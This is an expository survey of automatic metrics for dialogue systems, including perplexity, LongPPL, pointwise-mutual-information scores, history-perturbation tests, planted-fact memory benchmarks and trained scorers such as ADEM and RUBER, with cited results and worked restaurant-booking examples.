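*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested several methods of compressing language models for financial work. Perplexity on general text ranked the compressed models correctly for classification tasks but not for questions with numerical answers. A model compressed with GPTQ had better perplexity than one compressed with AWQ but did worse on all the numerical tests. A third method, Wanda, preserved much more of the model's ability to classify text than its ability to answer numerical questions, which largely collapsed. A single perplexity figure can't show this difference.

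### A proof about copying bits

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can favour the less correct model to an extreme degree. They used a task where correctness is easy to define, in which the model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to repeat the string exactly. The model always outputs the bit to which it assigns the higher probability.

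The proof starts with a long string that the model copies correctly, then flips one of its bits. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues covers most current language models. Under that theorem, if two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, the model's predictions for them are almost identical. In a long enough string, one bit is a small enough fraction. So the model responds to the altered string by writing out the original, and gets the flipped bit wrong.

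In the correct answer to the altered string, every bit except the flipped one is about as predictable as before. The flipped bit is very surprising, so it adds a large term to the log-perplexity, but the computer's arithmetic limits the size of that term. The formula divides it by the length of the string, so the error's contribution shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. If the model copies the original with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the string it gets wrong approaches zero, the best possible score.

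For example, suppose a model copying a string of bits gives each correct bit a probability of 0.999, except in one position, where it gives the correct bit only 0.001 and so gets it wrong. Its log-perplexity falls from 0.070 for a string of 100 bits to 0.008 for 1,000 and 0.002 for 10,000, although the copy is wrong at all three lengths.

The same averaging also affects training. As the loss on the altered string approaches zero, the training signal that would correct the model's mistake also approaches zero.

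Veličković and colleagues checked the result on a small model trained only to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. The original string was all zeros, and the altered one ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, both models kept giving the zeros a high probability, but the probability they gave the final 1 collapsed. The log-perplexities of the two strings also moved closer together. Gemma's results are noisy because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn before the string was complete, but they show the same trend.

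The theorem guarantees that such strings exist once they are long enough, but it doesn't establish how common they are in ordinary text. A ten-word reply is also far too short for the error's effect on perplexity to disappear. However, developers average over all the tokens in a dialogue test set, which contains many thousands, so a few wrong times and prices can have just as little effect on the average.

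### How accurate a confident model has to be

Perplexity has another problem besides averaging. Veličković and colleagues argue that it can mislead even when the answer is a single token, because it combines how often a model is right with how confident it is.

To separate the two, they consider a model that makes two-way choices, always with the same confidence c. It gives its preferred option a probability of c and the other option 1 − c. If a is its accuracy, its log-perplexity is

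L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.67, while one that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.95 has a log-perplexity of 0.93. The second model is more accurate but has a worse perplexity, because each wrong answer adds 3.0 to the sum at a confidence of 0.95, compared with 0.9 at a confidence of 0.6.

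Setting the two log-perplexities equal gives the accuracy a′ that a model with confidence c′ needs to match the score L of an earlier one:

a′ = (L + log(1 − c′)) / (log(1 − c′) − log c′)

| Confidence of the new model | Accuracy it needs to match 60% at confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.95 | 79% |
| 0.99 | 86% |
| 0.999 | 90% |

As confidence approaches 1, so does the required accuracy. A completely confident model that makes a single mistake has infinite perplexity.

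Perplexity can also favour a less accurate model because it is more confident. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.55. If its confidence rises to 0.8 while its accuracy drops to 80%, its log-perplexity improves to 0.50, so a developer choosing by perplexity would pick this version even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

Perplexity penalizes overconfidence, which makes sense if somebody is going to use the probabilities, for example to decide when the system should ask a question instead of answering. A model that is right 70% of the time should not be 95% confident, and with a confidence of 0.7 it would score 0.61 and win the first comparison. But the person booking a table sees only the reply. The less accurate model would also do worse if the system picked its answers at random according to their probabilities, as many chatbots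 do. The 60% model would then give the right answer 52% of the time, and the overconfident 70% model 68%.

### When the test data differ from the training data

To see how often perplexity picks the wrong model in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small model on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps over 5,000 training steps, then measured each copy's log-perplexity and accuracy on new strings.

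On strings of the lengths used in training, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy on these strings had one of the worst perplexities on them and was one of the most confident in the whole experiment.

This result comes from one small model on a task that researchers chose because such models find it hard, so it shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does so in dialogue. A similar reversal had already appeared in a chat assistant. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a language model to answer requests and tracked its perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Perplexity rose as training went on, which normally means that a model is memorizing its training data,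 yet ChatGPT rated the model's replies as increasingly good. The developers therefore chose a version by hand, using 50 example requests, instead of relying on perplexity. Growing overconfidence would explain the pattern, though they did not test for it.

Veličković and colleagues don't propose a replacement for perplexity. For the averaging problem, at least, there is one.

### LongPPL: counting only the tokens that need the context

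Perplexity's weakness was most obvious in long documents. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, which can only handle 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity on long texts as models built for much longer inputs. A model can evidently achieve low perplexity using only the nearby words. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity ranked long-context models differently from tasks that required finding an answer somewhere in the text.

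Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to the choice of tokens used to compute perplexity. In one of their tests, the model has to find a number in a long list and report it in a set sentence. Only the number depends on the list, and most of the sentence follows from the question. Perplexity computed on the number alone tracked the model's accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence had almost no relation to accuracy.

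Ordinary text has no marked answers, so the LongPPL metric uses a separate evaluator model to find the important tokens. The evaluator predicts each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. LongPPL keeps a token if it meets two conditions. The full text must raise the token's log-probability by more than 2, making it over seven times as likely. The log-probability with the full text must also be above −2, a probability of about 0.14, which removes tokens that are hard to predict even with all the preceding text. The metric is the tested model's perplexity on the remaining tokens.

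Fang and colleagues computed both metrics for a range of models on 50 long government reports and correlated them with the models' scores on three tests of long-text understanding. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The strict selection matters, because keeping all the tokens and giving more weight to those that benefited from the distant text produced correlations of only −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17. The evaluator also has to be good at using long texts. An 8-billion-parameter model was good enough, but letting each model select its own tokens didn't work.

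Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the reports depended strongly on distant text. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used a version of LongPPL on the same kind of report and selected only 1.42% of the tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reported a higher share because it also counted tokens whose predictions improved only slightly, which LongPPL leaves out. It found that doubling the available context improved the predictions for over 40% of tokens in almost all its settings.

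LongPPL did worse than plain perplexity in a study of mathematical reasoning. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 14 styles of worked solution to school maths problems. They wanted to predict from the solutions alone which style would produce the most accurate model. Plain perplexity, measured before fine-tuning, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the resulting accuracy (a positive figure means that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy). Two versions of LongPPL reached 0.60 and 0.62. LongPPL probably did worse because the solutions were too short for its correction for distant text to make much difference.

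Chat replies are also short, so they may contain few of the tokens that LongPPL selects. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that LongPPL often became unstable, with occasional huge values, on texts with fewer than ten selected tokens, and excluded those texts. The whole restaurant conversation fits within 4,096 tokens, so the evaluator's two predictions would be identical and LongPPL would select no tokens.

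The idea can be adapted by having the evaluator predict the reference reply with and without the booking record, instead of with and without distant text. The record would mainly help it predict "7". On that word alone, the fluent model's perplexity is 20 and the accurate model's is 1.1, so the accurate model correctly ranks first. A developer would have to pool the selected words from many conversations to get a stable figure. The problem with confidence would remain, because a model that got 70% of the booking times right with a confidence of 0.95 could still score worse than a less confident one that got 60% right.

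### Where perplexity tracked human ratings

The best evidence for perplexity as a dialogue metric comes from Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained many versions of it for *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, varying the number of layers, the length of training and other design details. They measured each version's perplexity on human replies from social media, then had crowd workers judge its own replies.

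The workers judged whether each reply made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to that conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific, so a chatbot that relies on generic replies scores low.

Each version replied to 1,477 short conversation histories, and five workers judged every reply. Perplexity explained 93% of the variance in sensibleness between versions and 94% of the variance in specificity (correlations of about −0.96 and −0.97). The result also held when people chatted freely with the versions. The ratings were stable, since seven repeats of the test on the best version gave SSA scores with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

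This is a far better result than any overlap metric achieved in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, though that study compared single replies and this one compared averages for whole systems. A model that predicts people's replies better should also write better ones, at least when everything else is equal. Nearly everything else was equal in this experiment, since all the versions used the same training data, vocabulary and method of picking words.

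The result is little evidence about whether replies are supported by a source text, because Meena had none. The workers were told to mark factual errors as not making sense, but the fixed histories were mostly small talk about hobbies, opinions and feelings, with hardly any factual questions.

### Where people preferred the model with worse perplexity

A few months later, the BlenderBot study found exceptions. Roller and colleagues compared models with 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters that shared a vocabulary. The larger model had the better average perplexity on four sets of conversations, 8.59 compared with 8.98. But when human judges read pairs of conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to for a long time, they picked the smaller model 56% of the time.

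The 56% win is weak evidence by itself. If it rests on about 140 judgments, as many of the study's other comparisons do, it could easily be chance. The gap in perplexity was also small, and the two models did equally well when judges chose which speaker sounded more human. Human preferences matched perplexity when the gap was large. Fine-tuning the smaller model on conversations lowered its perplexity from 13.71 to 8.98, and the share of judges who preferred it to Meena rose from 53% to 75%.

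The stronger evidence comes from changing how a model picks its words. When the 2.7-billion-parameter model searched for the most probable reply, its replies averaged about 9.5 tokens. When it had to write at least 20 tokens, judges preferred the longer replies 83% of the time in conversations that the model held with itself. Against Meena, the version with the minimum length won 75% of comparisons and the version without it won 50%. Both versions are the same model and have the same perplexity, because the minimum length affects only what the model writes, not the probability it gives to a human reply.

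Another experiment searched the training conversations for a human-written reply and gave it to the model as a suggestion. This slightly worsened the 2.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity, from 8.98 to 9.78. In a test with a smaller model, judges still preferred the version with suggestions when neither version had a minimum reply length, but the advantage disappeared when both had one.

| | Meena | BlenderBot |
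|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Versions of one chatbot | Different sizes, with and without suggested replies |
| Method of picking words | Same for all versions | Varied |
| Question to the judges | Does this reply make sense? Is it specific? | Who would you rather talk to? Who sounds more human? |

The method of picking words probably matters most, since the Meena study found the same thing when it varied that method without changing the model or its perplexity. The best version of Meena had an SSA of 72%. Limiting the choice at each step to the 40 most likely tokens raised this to 74%, and a rule against repeating earlier turns helped raise it to 79%, about halfway between the original score and the human score of 86%.

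The results also depend on what the judges were asked. People may prefer a chattier bot even if its replies make no more sense, and neither study asked whether a source supported the bot's claims. BlenderBot sometimes asked users what pets they had after they had mentioned a dog, the same mistake as in reply D. Roller and colleagues warn that short, friendly conversations rarely expose such failures.

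Perplexity is a reasonable way to compare versions of one model during development, as long as the data, the vocabulary and the method of picking words stay the same. Finished chatbots usually differ in all three, so perplexity is a poor way to choose between them.

### Scoring the reply the system wrote

Ordinary perplexity does not score the system's own reply, so an obvious alternative is to score each reply directly with a language model. This requires no reference reply, but it gives better scores to predictable text, which may be dull or wrong.

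Meena can give a less interesting reply a higher probability than a more interesting one. Adiwardana and colleagues asked it "Why do you like the ocean?" and searched for the replies to which it gave the highest probability. The top one was "Why don't you like the ocean?", and several of the next were variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. Replies picked at random, such as one about snorkeling and studying marine biology in Hawaii, were much more interesting but had far lower scores.

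Probability was still useful for choosing among a small number of replies. Sampling 20 replies and keeping the most probable one raised SSA by about 10 points over sampling just one, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20.

Repetition also lowers perplexity. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), of the two sample texts with the lowest perplexity, one consisted of repetitions and the other used very simple language. The text with the highest perplexity was short and well-formed but used the word "carrot" in an unusual way. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) compared two text generators using two scoring models that agreed almost perfectly. In one comparison, the generator with 4.6 times lower perplexity was judged no better in quality, apparently because it often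 repeated chunks of sensible text.

Predictable text isn't more likely to be true. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models with models trained to protect the privacy of people in the training data. The privacy-protecting models often wrote text with lower perplexity, but the ordinary ones scored higher on FactScore, which measures the share of a text's claims that a reference source supports. Across individual texts, perplexity did not predict factual accuracy.

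In the restaurant example, reply C ("Sure, happy to help with that!") would probably score well because it is a stock phrase. Reply B would score about as well as the reference reply if the scoring model wasn't given the booking record, since 7 and 9 are both ordinary times for dinner. Giving the model the record should make "7" more likely than "9", but this affects only one word in ten. Likelihood ratios, which compare a reply's probability with and without the conversation, can offset the advantage of stock phrases.

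## Tests that change the conversation and watch what happens to the reply

A reply can suit a conversation by luck. Many people who ask a restaurant about Friday want a table that evening, so a system that offers everyone a table for Friday will often give a suitable reply without using what the customer said. Perturbation tests check whether a system uses the conversation at all. The tester alters the history in a known way and measures how much the output changes. If deleting "There are two of us" leaves both the reply and its probability the same, the system wasn't using that sentence.

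A changed reply doesn't show that the system is grounded, because a system can react to a change in the conversation and still use the information wrongly. Suppose the user asks about Saturday instead, and the system that wrote reply B offers a table at 9 on Saturday. It is sensitive to the day but still gets the time wrong.

An unchanged reply is evidence that the model ignored the history only if the change removed the information. If a user mentioned the number of guests twice, deleting one mention leaves the other. A capable model can also sometimes repair damaged text. *Unnatural Error Correction*, a 2023 study, found that GPT-4 could handle even sentences in which the letters of every word were out of order, so a recent model that gives the same reply to a scrambled history may have unscrambled it first.

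### Ten ways to damage a history

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known perturbation test in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* They measured how much the perplexity of the human reply rose when they damaged the history before it. Five of their ten changes affected whole turns: keeping only the last one, dropping the first, dropping the last, shuffling the order and reversing it. The other five affected the words inside every turn: shuffling them, reversing their order, dropping 30% at random, dropping all nouns and dropping all verbs.

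The four datasets were everyday conversations (DailyDialog), chats between strangers playing assigned characters (Persona Chat), a game in which two people work out which friend they have in common (MutualFriends) and artificial restaurant bookings (bAbI). Two of the models were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and one of these also had attention, a mechanism for looking back at particular words. The third model was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models.

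On Persona Chat, the transformer had the lowest perplexity but reacted least to the damage.

| Model | Perplexity | Rise with words shuffled | Rise with turns reversed | Rise with only the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 43.24 | 1.29 | 13.11 | 3.27 |
| LSTM with attention | 42.90 | 2.03 | 11.61 | 4.44 |
| Transformer | 40.78 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 1.90 |

Shuffling the words within every turn raised the transformer's perplexity by only 0.01. Sankar and colleagues suggest that it may have treated each turn as an unordered bag of words. Such a model couldn't distinguish "Friday is full but Saturday is free" from "Saturday is full but Friday is free". The transformer also had the lowest perplexity of the models compared, so a developer choosing by that metric would have picked it.

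The transformer did use earlier turns when the task depended on them. On MutualFriends, its perplexity was 10.63 with the full history and rose by 20.11 when only the last turn remained. Shuffling the words raised it by only 0.07.

A large rise in perplexity is harder to interpret than a small one. Sankar and colleagues count greater sensitivity as better, but a model may also do badly on a damaged history because it is unlike anything in the training data. Shuffling the turns of the restaurant bookings raised the perplexity of the LSTM with attention from 1.06 to about 42. That model may have understood the order of events or memorized a rigid script. The models were also tiny by current standards (the transformer had two layers), so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

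### Scoring a reply by what the history adds

The same comparison can score a single reply. *Learning from Perturbations* (Zhou, Li and Li, 2021) subtracts a reply's log-probability after a damaged history from its log-probability after the real one, and uses the difference as a training reward. A stock phrase gets a reward near zero because it is about equally likely after either history. On DailyDialog, damaging the history raised perplexity by an average of 3.69 for the model trained this way and 2.71 for the ordinary model. The standard deviations over five runs were 1.65 and 1.18, so the improvement is uncertain.

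Removing the history completely gives the likelihood-ratio score:

score = log P(reply | history) − log P(reply)

This score, also called pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts log P(reply) from the reply's log-probability given the conversation, which removes the advantage a phrase gets from being common everywhere. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to stop chatbots answering everything with "I don't know". When they asked their model "How old are you?", "I don't know" had a higher average log-probability (−0.79) than "Twenty-five" (−1.64).

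The numbers below are invented to show how this works on the restaurant replies. They are natural logarithms for each whole reply, from a model given the conversation but not the booking record.

| | Candidate reply | log P(reply given history) | log P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct paraphrase | −16 | −27 | 11 |
| B | wrong time | −14 | −30 | 16 |
| C | generic reply | −6 | −7 | 1 |
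| D | right time, needless question | −23 | −38 | 15 |

C is by far the most probable reply, but it is nearly as probable without the conversation, so its score is close to zero. B scores highest because the restaurant's name and the day both come from the conversation. Without the booking record, the reference reply would score about the same as B, as it would with plain probability.

D's first sentence scores 16, the same as B. Its question then lowers the score by one point, assuming the model assigns "How many are you?" a slightly lower probability once the user has given the number. If the probability didn't drop, D would get no penalty.

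The score has two weaknesses when a system uses it to choose replies. Li and colleagues warn that subtracting log P(reply) penalizes all fluent language, including good replies, so the system may choose an ungrammatical one. A reply can also easily raise its score by repeating the user's words, because PMI is symmetric between reply and history, and so also measures how much easier the reply makes it to guess what the user said. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, somebody asks what the other person did with a man in the bar last night. Reranking by mutual information put "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night" first, while an ordinary model answered "Nothing at all."

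### Correlation with human ratings

Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *C-PMI*, built a dialogue metric on conditional pointwise mutual information. They started from FED, an existing metric that judges a reply by what a language model expects the user to say next. If "That's really interesting!" is a more likely follow-up than "That's really boring", the reply counts as interesting. Their version replaces the likelihood of each follow-up with

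C-PMI = log [P(history, reply, follow-up) × P(follow-up) / (P(history, follow-up) × P(reply, follow-up))]

The formula measures how strongly the history and the reply are still associated once the follow-up is known. A weaker remaining association means the follow-up accounts for more of the link between them. In practice, the metric only approximates the formula because it averages log-probabilities per token over texts of different lengths.

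On 455 annotated examples from conversations with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku, the average Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.147 to 0.239.

| Human rating | FED, as rerun by Ren and colleagues | FED with C-PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.325 | 0.482 |
| Engaging | 0.176 | 0.370 |
| Specific | 0.230 | 0.287 |
| Correct | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| Relevant | 0.134 | 0.128 |

The gains are largest for how interesting and engaging a reply is. Correctness and relevance are the ratings closest to groundedness, but correctness barely improves and relevance doesn't improve at all. FED's previously published correlations, 0.262 for correctness and 0.199 for relevance, were both higher than the new metric's.

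A better estimate of the probabilities might help. Guo, Huang and Kong (2026) argue in *PMIScore* that a language model's raw probabilities are too sensitive to surface wording and favour short texts. They instead train a small network to score real pairs of history and reply high and random mismatches low. With the right training objective and enough data, its output approaches the true ratio. On artificial data with known ratios, it was more accurate than earlier methods.

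The formula doesn't necessarily give copied replies low scores, although Guo and colleagues also expect it to because such replies add no new information. A sentence that repeats the user's unusual words is very unlikely on its own and may be much more likely after the user has said them. A better estimate wouldn't help with reply B either, unless the input included the booking record.

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, put the source text into the ratio. Their PMI-Faith score is log P(reply | source text, history) − log P(reply | history). Suppose a model gives "7" and "9" a probability of 0.2 each without the booking record, and 0.9 and 0.01 with it. The time then adds 1.5 to the reference reply's score and subtracts 3.0 from B's. B's score can still be positive if the record raises the log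 probability of the rest of the reply by more than 3.0.

On about 11,000 human-labelled replies, PMI-Faith had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the labels. Q², a metric that generates questions about the reply and searches the source text for the answers, had a correlation of 0.45. Leaving the conversation history out of PMI-Faith lowered its correlation to 0.53, since many replies only make sense after the previous turn. The comparison with Q² somewhat favours PMI-Faith, because Nandwani and colleagues counted generic replies as unfaithful, and a likelihood ratio gives such replies low scores. When they used the ratio to choose a system's words, the system couldn't produce greetings and pleasantries. With no weight on ordinary likelihood and no limit on the vocabulary, it produced strings of unrelated names and word fragments.

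### When ignoring the history is right

Perturbation tests can penalize a system for ignoring parts of the conversation it doesn't need. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the history from 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten exchanges long. They tested Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 compared each reply with the same model's reply to the full history, judging its quality and whether it stayed on topic.

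| What remained of the history | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns, with one-sentence summaries of the assistant's | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's turns only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard here, since it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the two confidence intervals. One of the researchers checked the judge by scoring 80 of the comparisons, and agreed with it on quality in 74 of them.

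The reduced histories did well partly because many turns don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as new requests that made sense alone. For example, a user who asks for an outline of an imaginary Christopher Nolan film and then for a Wes Anderson one gives the system no reason to use its first answer. An unchanged reply is a fault only if the deleted text should have affected it, and testers have to decide whether it should before they run the test.

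Keeping a model's old replies in the history can also make its new ones worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting from its earlier answer, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that answer was left out of the history. A language model found this sort of carry-over in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%).

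Huang and colleagues reran the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replacing the assistant's turns with unrelated filler of the same length, and every case disappeared. They conclude that the cause was the content of the old replies rather than the length of the history. The UMAP example supports this, but the filler test is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the earlier replies left the model nothing to carry over. They also didn't rerun the cases with the original history to see how many would have disappeared by chance.

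*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with checkable answers, so scoring did not depend on a judge's preferences. Simulated users revealed each task over several turns. The researchers then replayed the users' messages with every earlier assistant turn replaced by "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but the change varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 when the task was to call software functions and fell by 0.133 when it was to write code, where earlier drafts are presumably useful.

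Li and colleagues also replaced one assistant turn at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it was given the same task all at once. Of these replacements, 57.6% made no difference to the final score, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the score. Some of that is probably luck, because each conversation had about six replacements and the models' output varied between runs. When the researchers ran 60 of the strongest replacements three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Any test of this kind needs repeat runs with the history unchanged, to measure how much the output varies on its own.

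Keeping the full history can reduce accuracy much more in long conversations. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models answered about 60% of questions correctly during the first five turns but about 10% after turn 20. In dialogues where the questions never became harder, the same models answered 10% to 14% correctly over turns 21 to 100 with the full history, and 82% to 86% with a verified summary of the current state. A good system would therefore ignore much of a long history but keep the facts that still matter.

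### Planting a fact and asking for it later

In a planted-fact test, the tester chooses a fact, has the user mention it, and later asks a question that depends on it, so the tester doesn't have to guess which parts of the history matter. In Cheng, Ru and colleagues' *AMEMGYM* (2026), a language model first writes ten questions for each of 20 invented users, then works out which facts about the user, such as experience level or teaching style, would change the answers. It also plans how those facts change over ten periods of the user's life.

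A second language model plays the user. Each session opens with a prepared message that implies a few of the facts, and the conversation continues from the assistant's reply. For example, someone who has become vegetarian might ask for a week of dinners without meat. At the start and after each period, the assistant answers all ten questions by choosing among four to seven options. Each question depends on at least two facts, and the right answer can change when the facts do. Human checkers reviewed 200 samples and scored the messages 99.1% on average for conveying the intended facts.

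Plain accuracy would mix memory with general ability, so the test also calculates

memory score = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy with the facts supplied − accuracy of guessing)

An assistant that gets 50% right, when guessing would get 20% and having the facts would get 85%, has a memory score of 0.46.

The test follows a wrong answer with a direct question about each relevant fact. If the assistant answers all of these correctly, it failed to use its memory. If it gets one wrong, the test checks its answer to the same question from around the time the user revealed the fact. If that earlier answer was also wrong, the assistant never stored the fact properly, which is a write failure, and if it was right, the error is a read failure.

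In reply D, the system asks how many guests there are after the user has said two. If it answers "two" when asked directly, it had the fact but didn't use it, so a bigger memory would probably not help.

All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested scored above 80% when given the facts, but most fell below half that level as the conversations grew longer. Among eight models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best memory score, 0.336, and GPT-4o mini the worst, 0.149. These are old models now. Scores also depended on the memory system. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.203 with the whole conversation in its input and 0.291 when it extracted important facts into a separate store and searched that. A version that kept rewritten notes in its input scored only 0.172. Its failure rates were 29% for writing to memory, 24% for reading from it and 12% for using what it knew.

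These scores are reliable only if the assistant takes part in the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score dropped from 0.269 to 0.204 when it read transcripts of GPT-4.1's conversations instead of holding its own. The same change moved the best memory system down three places in the ranking.

The direct questions don't show whether a missing fact wasn't stored properly or the search failed to find it, though. *WhenLoss* (2026) separates these failures by giving the answering model either the original turns that contain the answer, everything in the memory store, or only what the search retrieved. If answers are worse with the full store than with the original turns, that suggests a problem with writing to memory. If they are worse still with only the retrieved notes, that suggests a problem with the search. The first comparison can overstate how much information was lost, since the model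 may also struggle with the format of the stored notes.

Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier because they reveal that some fact about the user matters, a hint the system doesn't get before reply D. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) instead uses open-ended requests, such as asking for a plan that draws on several earlier sessions. It checks each request with a perturbation test, in which a model answers with all the relevant sessions, then with some removed, then with more removed. The request stays in the benchmark only if two judge models agree that the answer got worse both times.

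This filter removes requests that a system could answer just as well without remembering much. Qing and colleagues then hid the relevant sessions among others that shared their vocabulary but were unrelated to the request. Systems that did well on ordinary recall tests often did badly here. Even when they retrieved the right sessions, they often failed to combine them or used details from the wrong ones.

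## Trained scorers of relevance and detectors of contradiction

A likelihood ratio relies on a language model trained to generate text. Researchers have also trained models specifically to score replies. Some learn from human ratings. Others learn from ordinary conversations, by distinguishing the actual reply from one taken from a different conversation. Contradiction detectors are narrower and only check whether a reply conflicts with what came before it.

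### Fitting human ratings

ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model) learns from human ratings. To train it, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, collected four replies to each of 1,026 Twitter conversations. Two came from retrieval systems, one from a neural network and one from a person. Crowd workers rated the 4,104 replies for appropriateness from 1 to 5.

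ADEM turns the history, the reference reply and the system's reply into vectors c, r and r̂, and computes

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

The first term measures how well the reply matches the history, and the second how well it matches the reference reply. M and N are matrices trained to bring the scores as close as possible to the human ratings. The constants α and β put the result on the 1 to 5 scale.

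On 616 replies held back from training, ADEM had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.10 for ROUGE and 0.05 for BLEU-2. Versions that used only the history or only the reference reply reached 0.37 and 0.35. The system-level correlation was 0.95, but it was calculated from only four sources of replies.

In practice a metric has to score systems that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Lowe and colleagues imitated this by leaving each source out of the training data in turn. On replies from the missing source, the correlation averaged 0.15, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.03. Some of that drop is expected because replies from one source probably vary less in quality than replies from four. Even so, a metric with a correlation of 0.15 is very little help to someone testing a new system.

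Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) then tried to fool the metric in *Re-evaluating ADEM* by altering or replacing Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average.

| Reply scored | Average ADEM score | How often it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 2.75 | |
| Same words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

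ADEM also ranked replies badly, which a low average alone wouldn't cause. It scored one stock phrase above the genuine reply in 87% of conversations. In a search of 470,000 tweets for the replies it scored highest, ADEM gave the top replies an average of 3.93, while people gave a sample of its top choices an average of 1.9.

The formula explains part of this. Once the history and the reference reply are fixed, the score is a linear function of the reply's vector, so a reply whose vector lies halfway between those of a good reply and a bad one gets the average of their scores, whatever the reply means. The training method also discourages high and low scores, because it penalizes large errors heavily and a guess near the average is rarely far wrong. The human ratings are also biased. Lowe and colleagues warn that people often rate generic replies highly because such replies suit so many conversations,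 and a model trained on these ratings will do the same, which would help reply C.

### Telling real replies from random ones

Negative sampling avoids the cost of collecting ratings. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, used it on about 1.45 million exchanges from a Chinese internet forum. Each training step starts with a user's message, q, and the reply a person gave to it, r. The program draws another reply, r⁻, at random from elsewhere in the collection. A neural network scores both as replies to q, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then adjusts itself to reduce

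J = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

Here s is the network's score and Δ is the margin by which the real reply's score should exceed the random reply's. Suppose Δ is 0.5. If the real reply scores 0.6 and the random one 0.4, J is 0.3 and training pushes the two scores apart. If they score 0.9 and 0.2, J is zero and the pair has no effect on training.

RUBER combines this network's score with the similarity between the reply and a reference reply. The network's scores alone had Spearman correlations of 0.43 and 0.42 with volunteers' ratings of two systems' replies, and averaging them with the similarity scores raised these correlations to 0.49 and 0.45. The volunteers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.50 and 0.47 on average, so RUBER agreed with the volunteers about as well as they agreed with each other.

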